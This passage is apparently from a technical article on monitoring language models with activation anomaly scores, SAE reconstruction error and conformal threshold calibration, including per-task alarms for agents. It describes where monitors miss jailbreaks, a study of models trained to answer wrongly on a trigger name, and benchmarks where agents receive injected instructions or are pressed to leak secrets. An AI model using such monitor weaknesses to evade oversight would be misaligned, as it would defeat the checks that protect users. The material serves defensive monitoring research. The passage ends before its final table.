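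Some process engineers now replace principal components with a learned sparse dictionary like that of an SAE, trained on normal readings. *Structured Pattern Discovery using Dictionary Learning for Incipient Fault Detection and Isolation* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method, which uses the squared length of the list of coefficients (the counterpart of an SAE's feature strengths) as T² and the squared length of the remainder as SPE. To trace an alarm, engineers add one entry per sensor to the dictionary and encode the reading again. Non-zero coefficients on the added entries indicate which sensors are faulty.

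Liu and colleagues also point out that the dictionary often reproduces part of a fault. The fault is then split between the coefficients and the remainder, and an early fault may be too small in either to raise an alarm. To address this, they learn a second, small dictionary for the suspicious part and pool readings over a moving window. An SAE monitor could miss a jailbreak for the same reason if the jailbreak looked partly like familiar text.

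### Which parts carry over to activations

T² can be applied directly to activations. Machine learning researchers call its square root the Mahalanobis distance and usually compute it over all directions instead of a chosen few. Two of the studies below tested it on language models.

The natural counterpart of SPE is the SAE's reconstruction error, ‖z − ẑ‖², where z is the activation and ẑ is the SAE's approximation of it. The match is inexact because engineers fit principal components only to data from normal operation, whereas most public SAEs were trained on broad collections of text. If that text included harmful conversations, the SAE has learned to reconstruct them too, and its error on them may be low.

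Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, added reconstruction error to a measure of surprising features. Their score for an activation with features f is

‖z − ẑ‖²/s + Σᵢ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error in training and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on one example in 1,000 adds 6.9 times its strength to the score, compared with 2.2 times for a feature active on one in ten. The researchers tested the idea on a small model trained only on simple stories without typing errors. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks also registered as unusual. The feature count carries information only if the SAE can use as many features as it needs, so they excluded SAEs that always keep the k largest.

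Reconstruction error alone has had a clearer test on images. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on the image model CLIP and used the SAE's error to decide when its features were reliable. The threshold was set so that 10% of calibration images exceeded it. Nearly all photos of aircraft and food from unfamiliar datasets were above the threshold, but 54% of satellite images were below it. Bird photos also exceeded it, although the SAE's training data had included photos from the same collection. The error therefore did not reliably separate new kinds of images from familiar ones.

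Other parts of the industrial method still apply only by analogy. The formulas for the limits assume normally distributed data, but SAE features are almost always zero, so they cannot be normally distributed. Contribution plots would help a reviewer interpret only one of the two statistics. The reviewer could read the names of the features that made a T²-type score high, but the contributions to reconstruction error come from individual coordinates of the activation, which have no names.

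### An early control chart for a neural network

In *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023) used control charts to monitor the internal activations of classifiers. In their largest experiment, the network sorted small photos into ten classes, and they monitored a layer with 16 numbers. Since the distribution of these numbers was unknown, they used data depth, which measures how central a point is within a cloud of reference points. An image raised an alarm if at most 5% of the reference images in its predicted class were equally or less central.

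The false alarm rate on the reference images was 5%, as intended. But the charts also flagged 30–54% of 10,000 new images from the same ten classes, depending on the measure of depth and the number of reference images. They flagged 73–93% of images from four classes that the network had never seen. The settings with the lowest false alarm rates also had the lowest detection rates.

Some of the extra alarms were for images the network had misclassified. These made up about a tenth of the new images, and the charts flagged roughly nine in ten of them. But at least a quarter of the correctly classified images also raised an alarm. One likely reason is that the researchers chose the training images the network classified most confidently as references. Leaving faults in the Phase I data makes the limits too wide, but choosing only confident examples probably made them too narrow. A developer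 who calibrates on tidy example prompts instead of a random sample of real conversations risks the same result.

### Anomalies in "quirky" language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection means looking for signs in a model's internal activity that it is producing an answer in an unusual way, without assuming a particular cause. The aim is to notice when a model gives answers that look right for the wrong reasons. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built a test for it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names resembling "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 resembling "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and other subjects.

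The researchers trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice names, then tested them on hard questions with other names of both kinds. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two behaviours with an average AUROC of 0.82 in Mistral and 0.74 in Llama. Counting SAE features that had never been active in training also reached 0.74 in Llama, and its results across datasets and layers had a 0.99 correlation with those of the Mahalanobis distance. The SAE therefore added almost no independent information, although it had been trained on the original Llama model rather than the modified one.

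These averages combine very different results. On the arithmetic datasets, the best detectors in Llama reached an AUROC of 1.00. On the population questions, detectors in Llama averaged 0.49, no better than guessing, even though the model had learned the faulty rule. On the same questions in Mistral, detectors averaged 0.91. Without examples of the anomaly, a developer could not know in advance which of these results to expect.

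Detection improved when the detector had access to the unlabelled test data as a batch. One such method raised the average AUROC to 0.94 in Mistral and 0.79 in Llama. Batch detection might suit a nightly review of the day's conversations, but not a monitor that has to stop the first attack.

All these figures compare hard Alice questions with hard Bob questions, so they do not give a false alarm rate. A threshold set on the easy training questions would probably flag many hard ones just because they are hard.

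### Local sparsity in SAE features

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests on language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. For each of six models, they gathered about 206,000 safe examples and recorded the activation at the last token of the model's response. The harmful test data came from three collections: requests for harmful content, hateful language, and jailbreaks.

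Their method relies on the observation that similar conversations use mostly the same few SAE features. They train the SAE on safe data, sort the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, and assign each new example to the nearest cluster. One version of the score is the example's distance from the cluster's centre, counting only features that are often active in safe data. The other version is the reconstruction error after adapting the SAE slightly to each cluster and selecting the features needed for that cluster. This second version is the method most similar to SPE in this comparison. The table gives averages over the five larger models, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters.

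| Score | Harmful examples in training | AUROC | Detection at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of bell curves | No | 0.903 | 61% |
| Distance from cluster centre | No | 0.904 | 47% |
| Cluster-adapted reconstruction error | No | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |

The first four methods have nearly the same AUROC, but their detection rates differ by up to 15 percentage points. Reconstruction error had the highest detection rate of the four, and a Gaussian mixture fitted to raw activations, without an SAE, was almost as good. The probe's lead would probably shrink on a kind of harm missing from its training data, which is the case the first four methods are meant to handle.

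A 5% false alarm rate is also very high. On the hypothetical service with a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, the best of these unsupervised methods would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day and detect 62 of the harmful conversations.

### Dimensions, samples and correlated tokens

T² over all directions can't be computed in its plain form when an activation has more dimensions than there are examples, because some directions show no variation and the formula divides by zero. Johnston and colleagues had this problem with one of their methods and had to discard those directions first.

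Having slightly more examples than dimensions is hardly better. Suppose a developer fits T² to 5,000 normal activations of 4,096 dimensions that follow a bell curve exactly. Their T² values will average about 4,100, and none can exceed 5,000. New normal activations will average about 22,700, so a limit set on the fitting data would flag nearly all of them. Capezza and colleagues split their data to avoid a milder form of this problem. With 206,000 examples, the average for new activations is only about 2% higher than for those used in fitting.

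Chen and colleagues argue that the effective number of dimensions is much smaller. In five of their models, the typical cluster needed only 18 to 41 principal components to account for 90% of the variation in its most frequently active features. But the clusters differ so much in spread that no single threshold suits them all. In Llama 3 8B, one threshold flagged 5% of safe examples overall, but it flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, and more than half in seven others. Chemical plants that switch between several normal operating modes have the same problem, and engineers often fit a separate model and limits for each mode.

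Using every token of a conversation gives a developer more data, but neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens provide far fewer than 500,000 independent readings. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, note that successive readings from high-frequency sensors are also correlated, and that ignoring this can cause many false alarms.

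Correlation between token scores can cause far more false alarms than expected. Suppose a monitor averages scores over 100 tokens, and the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on. The standard deviation of the average is then about four times what it would be if the tokens were independent. Limits meant to give a false alarm rate of 0.27% would instead give about 47%. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by taking one activation per response. Another solution is to set the threshold on scores for whole conversations, using methods that assume no particular distribution.

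### Unusual does not mean harmful

More data and better statistics can solve most of those problems, but an unusual conversation still isn't necessarily harmful. An industrial plant is supposed to run within a narrow range, so almost any departure is worth checking. People use a chat service for whatever they like, so a departure there may be harmless.

Chen and colleagues tested the cluster-distance score on two kinds of harmless text missing from their safe data: everyday situations to complete and ordinary requests for help. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the score flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text, depending on the model. In five of the six models, it flagged a larger share of this text than of the harmful examples. It detected 0–30% of the harmful examples, much less than in the main comparison, probably because this test pooled the examples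 instead of averaging over the three collections.

The other studies have milder versions of the same problem. The score used by Suresh and colleagues rises with every typo, so it will tend to flag people who type carelessly. In an earlier version of the test by Johnston and colleagues, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used the name Bob. When they added more names, detection got worse or stayed the same on all but one dataset, which suggests that the detectors were partly responding to the unfamiliar name. Conversely, a harmful request in ordinary language may not look unusual.

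Chen and colleagues fixed much of this by using labelled data, 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, to rescale the scores in each cluster. The cluster-distance score then flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text and detected 68–98% of the harmful examples. But the labelled examples came from the same collections as the test data, so the result does not show how the detector would handle another unfamiliar topic. The 1% sample also included more than 600 harmful examples, whereas researchers have trained useful probes with ten or fewer.

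Chen and colleagues advise against using such detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones. A more promising use is to choose which conversations people should read and label to train a probe. Reviewing a false alarm then takes a few minutes and still yields a labelled harmless example of a kind that may be missing from the probe's training data.

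## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate

Whichever score a monitor uses, the developer has to choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Developers usually hold back some harmless examples from training, called the calibration set, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that 1% of them score above it. The false alarm rate on new harmless traffic should then be near 1%, but it can miss that target by a wide margin because the top 1% of even a large calibration set contains few examples.

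Suppose the threshold is set so that 10 of the 1,000 harmless conversations in the calibration set score above it. A different 1,000 from the same traffic would have had different top scores, and so would have given a different threshold. In 90% of such samples, the true false alarm rate is between about 0.6% and 1.7%, or about 6,000 to 17,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily conversations. The rate is above 1% in 58% of samples.

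Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 datasets in which the scores of harmless and harmful examples followed two overlapping bell curves. In each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the false alarm rate in that dataset to 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the rate below 5% on new data from the same curves. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several splits of the data, did no better. Their solution is a form of Neyman-Pearson classification, which maximizes the detection rate while capping the false alarm rate.

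### Counting down from the highest score

The solution is to set the threshold slightly above the percentile, by an amount that can be calculated without knowing how the scores are distributed.

The monitor raises an alarm when a new score is above the r-th highest of m harmless calibration scores. Its true false alarm rate, q, is the share of all harmless traffic that scores above this threshold. To find the distribution of q, we can replace each calibration score with the share of harmless traffic that scores above it, so a conversation exactly at the edge of the top 3% gets the value 0.03. If there are no ties, these values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the scores looked like, because 3% of harmless traffic is in the top 3%, 10% is in the top 10%, and so on. The rate q is the r-th smallest of m such random numbers, so it follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution,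 with an average of r/(m + 1).

The true rate exceeds a target α only if fewer than r of the m conversations came from the top α of traffic. The probability of this is

P(q > α) = Σⱼ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j conversations out of m. The developer picks an acceptable risk of failure δ, such as 5%, and uses the largest r for which this probability is at most δ. With 1,000 conversations and a 1% target, r is 5. Only four calibration scores are above the threshold instead of ten, and the risk that the true rate exceeds 1% is 2.9%.

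The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score, r = 1. It fails if none of the m conversations came from the top α of traffic, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. For this to be at most δ, the developer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, guaranteeing a 5% false alarm rate takes 59 harmless conversations, a 1% rate takes 299 and a 0.1% rate takes 2,995, or roughly three divided by the target rate. Half of the example service's alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 0.006%, and guaranteeing that rate would take about 50,000 harmless conversations.

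A calibration set of the minimum size is enough for the guarantee, but the monitor detects fewer harmful cases than it would with a larger set. The table shows the effect for a 1% false alarm target at 95% confidence. For the last column, harmful scores follow a bell curve centred two standard deviations above the curve for harmless scores, as in the simulation by Tong and colleagues.

| Harmless conversations | Scores above the threshold | Average false alarm rate | Detection rate at that average |
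|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |

A threshold with a false alarm rate of exactly 1% would detect 37%. Harmless conversations are plentiful, so collecting 10,000 of them is probably one of the easiest ways to improve a monitor's detection rate.

### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control needs fewer examples because it makes a weaker promise. It grew out of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that works for many kinds of error. For false alarms, it amounts to choosing the lowest threshold for which

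(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of harmless calibration conversations and k is the number that score above the threshold. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next harmless conversation as if it were certain to raise a false alarm.

This works because the next conversation can be ranked together with the n calibration conversations. If the order of the data carries no information, it is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It raises an alarm only if it is among the k + 1 highest, which has probability (k + 1)/(n + 1). For a 1% target, this rule needs at least 99 harmless conversations to set a threshold, while the order-statistic rule needs 299.

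However, this probability is an average over both new conversations and all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 conversations, 37% of calibration sets would give a true false alarm rate above 1%, and one in 20 would give a rate above about 3%. A developer with a single calibration set cannot tell whether it is one of these. This average guarantee suits a service that often resets its threshold with fresh data, since high and low rates balance out over time. If the threshold will stay in place for months, the 95% guarantee is worth the extra examples.

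In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on a classifier for phishing and spam emails. With a 1% target and 100 legitimate emails for calibration, the false alarm rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the average was the same but the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 emails.

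They also use one calibration set for several responses. Each new email gets a p-value,

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

and a smaller p leads to a stronger response. An email with p above 0.10 passes, one between 0.01 and 0.10 goes to an analyst, and one at or below 0.005 is blocked. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails then reach an analyst or a stricter response, and at most 0.5% are blocked. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so blocking at 0.005 requires at least 199 legitimate calibration emails.

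### Upper confidence bounds

The order-statistic rule is a special case of a broader method that Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. For each possible threshold, the developer calculates an upper limit on the false alarm rate that holds with 95% confidence. The developer then chooses the lowest threshold where this limit is below the target and stays below it at every higher threshold.

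Because the false alarm rate can only fall as the threshold rises, the method can try many thresholds on the same data without the usual increase in the risk of picking one that only looks good by chance. A threshold with a true rate above 1% must be lower than the threshold at which the true rate is exactly 1%. The method can pick such a threshold only if the calculated limit at the exact 1% threshold was wrongly below 1%, which happens in at most 5% of calibration sets.

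The strictness of the threshold depends on the formula used for the limit on the false alarm rate. Each harmless conversation either triggers a false alarm or does not, so the number of false alarms in the calibration set follows a binomial distribution. The exact binomial limit gives the same threshold as the order-statistic rule, and Bates and colleagues recommend always using this limit in this case. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula, adds √(log(1/δ)/2n) to the observed rate. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, it would require about 15,000 harmless conversations even if none of them scored above the threshold.

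Chen and colleagues suggest a similarly loose formula for setting thresholds on their detectors but did not use it in their experiments. With 1,000 safe examples and a threshold at the 99th percentile, it guarantees a false alarm rate below 5.3%. The exact calculation gives a bound of 1.7% for the same threshold.

The next table compares the rules for 1,000 harmless conversations and a target false alarm rate of 1%. Some studies of language models use the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which is related to Hoeffding's inequality but tighter.

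| Rule | Scores above the threshold | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Order statistic or exact binomial limit | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus bound | 3 | 0.40% | 1.0% |

The broader method is useful when some false alarms matter more than others. A developer could assign a loss of 1 to a blocked answer and 0.01 to a second automated check, then cap the average loss. The exact binomial limit no longer applies to such losses, so the choice of formula matters more. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses confidence bounds to decide when a language model should withhold an answer. At strict targets, Hoeffding's inequality could certify a threshold in 51 of 716 test configurations, a bound that accounts for variance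 in 72, and a bound based on betting strategies in 80.

### What the guarantee does not cover

All of these rules control the average false alarm rate over harmless traffic. If 95% of that traffic is general chat with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and 5% is security questions with a rate of 10.5%, the overall rate is 1%. A 1% guarantee therefore holds even though the monitor flags more than one in ten harmless security questions. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no method can use a finite calibration set to guarantee the rate for every individual input.

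A developer can guarantee the false alarm rate for a few groups chosen in advance by calibrating a separate threshold for each. Every group then needs its own 299 harmless conversations for a 1% rate. For ten guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs 99.5% confidence and at least 528 conversations. The same correction applies if a developer calibrates ten different probes on the same data and deploys the one that detects most, because that choice favours probes whose thresholds came out too low by luck. It is simpler to choose the probe first and then calibrate it on fresh data.

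Conformal risk control needs the calibration and new conversations to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The order-statistic and confidence-bound rules also need the conversations to be independent. Gao (2026) applies the order-statistic rule to activation monitors in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* and points out that exchangeability is not enough for it.

Dependence between calibration examples is easy to miss. Suppose 300 calibration conversations come from 30 users, and each user's ten conversations all score about the same. The set then contains only about 30 independent examples. If the developer uses the highest score as the threshold, the chance that the true false alarm rate across new users exceeds 1% is 74%, instead of the 5% it would be with 300 independent conversations. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) avoids this dependence when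 calibrating checks on mathematical reasoning by using only one solution per problem. The developer could similarly use only one conversation per user.

The most serious limitation is that the guarantee applies only to traffic like the calibration set. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read the internal states of four open language models. They set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, flagged 12–27% of the harmless user prompts. A linear probe on Llama 2 flagged about 20%.

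With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely raise the true rate above about 8%, so most of the error came from calibrating on the wrong kind of prompt. More Dolly prompts would not have helped. Calibrating on prompts from real users controlled the false alarm rate better.

A small change in traffic can matter when the target false alarm rate is low. Bista and colleagues bound the false alarm rate by α + ε, where ε is the difference between calibration and new traffic, measured as total variation distance. If 1% of harmless traffic is replaced by a new kind that always triggers the monitor, a 1% false alarm rate can double. In their data, a classifier calibrated for 1% on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection. When Kotte moved calibrated thresholds to a different dataset, they missed their target in 14 of 16 cases.

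### Tied scores

A linear probe rarely gives two conversations exactly the same score, but ties are common when a monitor rounds its scores, uses an SAE feature that is usually zero, or asks a language model for a probability. A threshold cannot separate conversations with the same score. If 3% of harmless conversations score exactly 0.9, a monitor that raises an alarm at "0.9 or above" flags all of them, while one that raises it only "above 0.9" flags none.

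The guarantees still hold if the monitor raises an alarm only when the score is strictly above the threshold. But the false alarm rate may then be far below the target, and the detection rate correspondingly lower.

Bista and colleagues show how large that loss can be. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, and Claude used only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o only 10. With Claude's scores, a threshold tuned on validation data for a 1% false alarm rate had an actual rate of 4.0%. Conformal calibration lowered the false alarm rate to 0.8% and the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o's scores, it lowered the false alarm rate from 1.5% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 88.7% to 56.4%. They concluded that GPT-4o's scores were not usable at the 1% target.

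Conformal calibration made little difference for a fine-tuned BERT classifier whose scores took 1,176 distinct values. The classifier's false alarm rate fell from 0.8% to 0.6%, and detection barely changed. The large gaps for the other two models therefore probably came from their coarse scores, not from too few calibration emails.

One solution is to use a finer score. When GPT-4o's answers were sampled with some randomness, averaging three answers instead of using one raised detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms still at about 0.5%. Another solution is to break ties at random, which raised detection for the original GPT-4o scores to 80.0% at a false alarm rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could pass one day and raise an alarm the next, which would be hard to explain to a reviewer or a user.

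### Label errors in the harmless set

Calibration assumes that every example in the calibration set is harmless, but a sample of real traffic may contain unnoticed attacks. Like faulty readings in Phase I data, these attacks usually raise the threshold, so the monitor misses more attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that hidden outliers lower the false alarm rate as long as they tend to score higher than normal examples.

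Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration conversations are attacks and have the 50 highest scores. Conformal risk control with a 1% target allows nine scores above the threshold, so the threshold is the tenth-highest attack score. The monitor will flag almost no harmless conversations but detect only about 20% of similar attacks.

Contamination is much rarer in ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one attack. The minimum sample for a 0.1% false alarm rate, 2,995 conversations, has a 26% chance. At that sample size, a single attack can raise the threshold substantially, because the threshold is the highest score in the sample.

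Deleting the highest scores on the assumption that they are attacks produces too many false alarms if they are actually harmless. For example, deleting the top ten from 1,000 clean conversations and then calibrating for 1% would give a false alarm rate of about 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people check the highest scores, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only confirmed outliers. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) instead adjusts the rank used for the threshold to allow for mislabelled examples.

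The opposite labelling error is more dangerous for the guarantee. If a labeller mistakes a harmless question about a cyberattack for a harmful one, that question is left out of the calibration set. Such questions tend to get the highest scores, so losing them has the same effect as deleting the top of the list. Leaving out ambiguous examples probably does the same.

### When the sample is too small

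If the calibration set is smaller than the minimum, no finite threshold can guarantee the target false alarm rate. Gao's rule is then to abstain by setting the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless units, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% rate. The monitor's false alarm rate was zero in that test, but only because it could not raise any alarms. A developer in this position has to collect more harmless examples, accept a higher target rate or accept a lower confidence level.

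With the order-statistic rule, the size of the calibration set alone determines whether a threshold is available. Some methods also abstain because of the scores. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which monitors the activations of models that control robots, describes a procedure that limits both false alarms and failures not detected early, and abstains if no threshold satisfies both limits.

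Balaji shows that such a guarantee can be misleading when a procedure often produces no threshold. Suppose a procedure produces a bad threshold in at most 5% of calibration sets, but produces any threshold at all in only 5% of them. Then every threshold it produces could be bad. More generally, the share of produced thresholds that are bad can be as high as δ divided by the probability of producing one. In one of Balaji's simulations, of a procedure for accepting a language model's solutions, only 0.4% of calibration sets gave a threshold, and 69% of those thresholds failed to meet their target, most by only a small margin. A developer who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one gives a usable threshold would run into this problem.

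### Results on reasoning and red-teaming data

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests conformal risk control and confidence-bound calibration on language model output. Its main scores come from separate models that read the text, not from activations, but the threshold rules work the same way for any score.

Their monitor scores the output as the model generates it and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. An alarm at any step of a safe output counts as a false alarm, so calibration depends on the most suspicious step of each output. They used the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound for the confidence limits.

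In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems, and a model trained to check reasoning gave each step a score. An alarm was false if the final answer was correct. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%. The other experiments tested for harmful output in FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, and in Anthropic's red-teaming data, where people tried over several turns to get a model to misbehave.

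Both rules kept the false alarm rate within its target on all three datasets. The only monitor to exceed its target was one of the sequential tests included for comparison, at targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

This is good evidence that the rules work on real scores, but weaker evidence that they would work in deployment. The calibration and test examples came from the same datasets, so the main assumption was almost guaranteed to hold. The targets were also lenient for a large chat service, ranging from 5% to 50% in one experiment. In Gao's audit of activation monitors on four benchmarks, false alarms on one benchmark's test data were well above a certified limit.

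Detection depended on the quality of the signal. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, the monitors detected nearly all harmful outputs. On the red-teaming data, they used Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and detected less than 80%. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs almost no extra computation, the probabilities that Mistral assigned to the tokens it wrote. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using this signal detected around half of the wrong solutions, while those using the separate model detected more than 90%.

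The same rules can cap the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate. On the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues found that this cap also held, but setting it low led to high false alarm rates. A misuse monitor would need at least 59 independent harmful examples to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and the guarantee would cover only attacks like those examples.

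## Counting false alarms per task instead of per example

A false alarm guarantee applies to the unit used for calibration, so calibrating on single prompts or single steps gives a guarantee per prompt or per step. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading their results. It may take dozens of steps, and the monitor scores each one. If one alarm stops the agent, the developer needs to know how many harmless tasks will raise at least one alarm, and the false alarm rate per step does not determine that number.

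### How false alarms compound

Suppose each step of a harmless task has probability p of raising a false alarm, and the task has n steps. If the steps are independent, all of them stay below the threshold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

false alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates the result for a rate of 5% per step:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate per task | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

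Steps in a real task share a topic, a user and much of their text, so they are not independent. Without assumptions about how they are related, the false alarm rate per task can be anywhere from p to np (capped at 100%). It is p if the same tasks raise an alarm at every step and the others never do, and np if no task raises more than one alarm. With ten steps at 5% each, between 5% and 50% of harmless tasks will raise an alarm. More data on individual steps won't narrow that range unless the developer records which steps belong to the same task.

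In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured where a real probe falls in this range. One AI agent held a secret, such as a token for deploying software, while a second agent asked for it over up to 20 rounds. A linear probe read the first agent's activations before each call to the model. At its chosen threshold, the probe flagged 5% of calls in control conversations where nobody asked for the secret. The agent never gave in during 51 test episodes with Qwen3-32B, which had a median of 23 calls. If the alarms had been independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. The probe flagged 30 of the 51, or 59%. Its alarms clustered in the same episodes, but far too little to keep the rate per episode near 5%.

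A monitor that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm during a single response. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied probes that warn when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself. They allowed false alarms on 5% of normal responses. To stay within that rate, a monitor that flagged tokens at random could flag only about one in 10,000. It would still catch 29–35% of the repetitive responses, because those ran to the maximum of 4,096 tokens, so it had more tokens to flag. A monitor that flags at random can therefore look informative when harmful tasks are longer than harmless ones.

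### Calibrating on the highest score in each task

To control false alarms per task, the developer runs the monitor over complete harmless calibration tasks, keeps the highest score from each, and applies the order-statistic rule to those scores. A task raises an alarm at some step exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the guarantee covers whole tasks. The steps within a task can depend on each other in any way, as long as the tasks are independent.

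Counting false alarms per task leaves far fewer calibration examples. A developer with 300 harmless tasks of 20 steps each has 300 examples instead of 6,000, which is just enough to guarantee a 1% rate per task with 95% confidence. The threshold also has to be much stricter. If each task has 20 independent steps, a 5% false alarm rate per task allows only 0.26% per step.

When Raghav raised the threshold until only 2 of the 51 harmless episodes triggered an alarm, the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the first leak, down from 33. Raghav chose this threshold using the test episodes to show the trade-off, so a threshold set in advance might do worse.

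Other studies of agents had somewhat better detection at higher target false alarm rates. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer, with thresholds set for false alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 20% per task. Over 200 random splits of the data, the actual rates on held-out tasks averaged 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0%, and the monitor detected 24%, 41% and 56% of failures. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the text of an agent's actions. When calibrated to flag 10% of successful runs, it detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Both monitors predict whether an agent will fail at its task, which may be easier or harder than recognising an attack.

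A single threshold for the whole task can make the monitor less sensitive than necessary. If harmless tasks tend to score high at one stage, for example when the agent opens a file of passwords, the threshold has to be above those scores even at stages where harmless tasks score lower. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls calibration on each run's maximum score simple but conservative, and also describes a threshold that changes over the course of a run. The developer calibrates this changing threshold as a whole, so that only the target share of successful runs ever crosses it.

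Another option is to improve the score before taking its maximum. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025) compared several ways to stop agents that were heading for a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, a language model judged the probability of success after each step. Stopping runs whenever this probability fell below 0.4 was meant to keep false alarms to 40%, but it stopped 60% of the successful runs. Calibrating the same scores on whole runs lowered the false alarm rate to 12% but cut detection of failures from 84% to 36%. The judge stated its probabilities in words, so tied scores may explain why the false alarm rate fell so far below 40%. With the same calibration, a score that combined the evidence from every step up to that point detected 78% of the failures at a false alarm rate of 31%.

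### Gao's audit of four benchmarks

Gao's audit from October 2026 tests calibration on task maxima directly on activation monitors. It covers four benchmarks:

- Models Under Pressure contains the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected. The monitor scores each input once.
- LASR tests whether a monitor can predict, before Llama-3.2-3B writes anything, that the model will refuse a request.
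- AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the results that an agent's tools return. The monitor predicts whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry them out.
- ST-WebAgentBench has an agent work in a browser with customer-management software. The monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

For each benchmark, Gao compared a monitor that uses only the visible text, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. Gao set thresholds on harmless calibration units, aiming for false alarm rates of at most 5% and at most 10% with 95% confidence, and fixed them before using the test data. The table shows the combined monitor's false alarm rate, followed by its detection rate.

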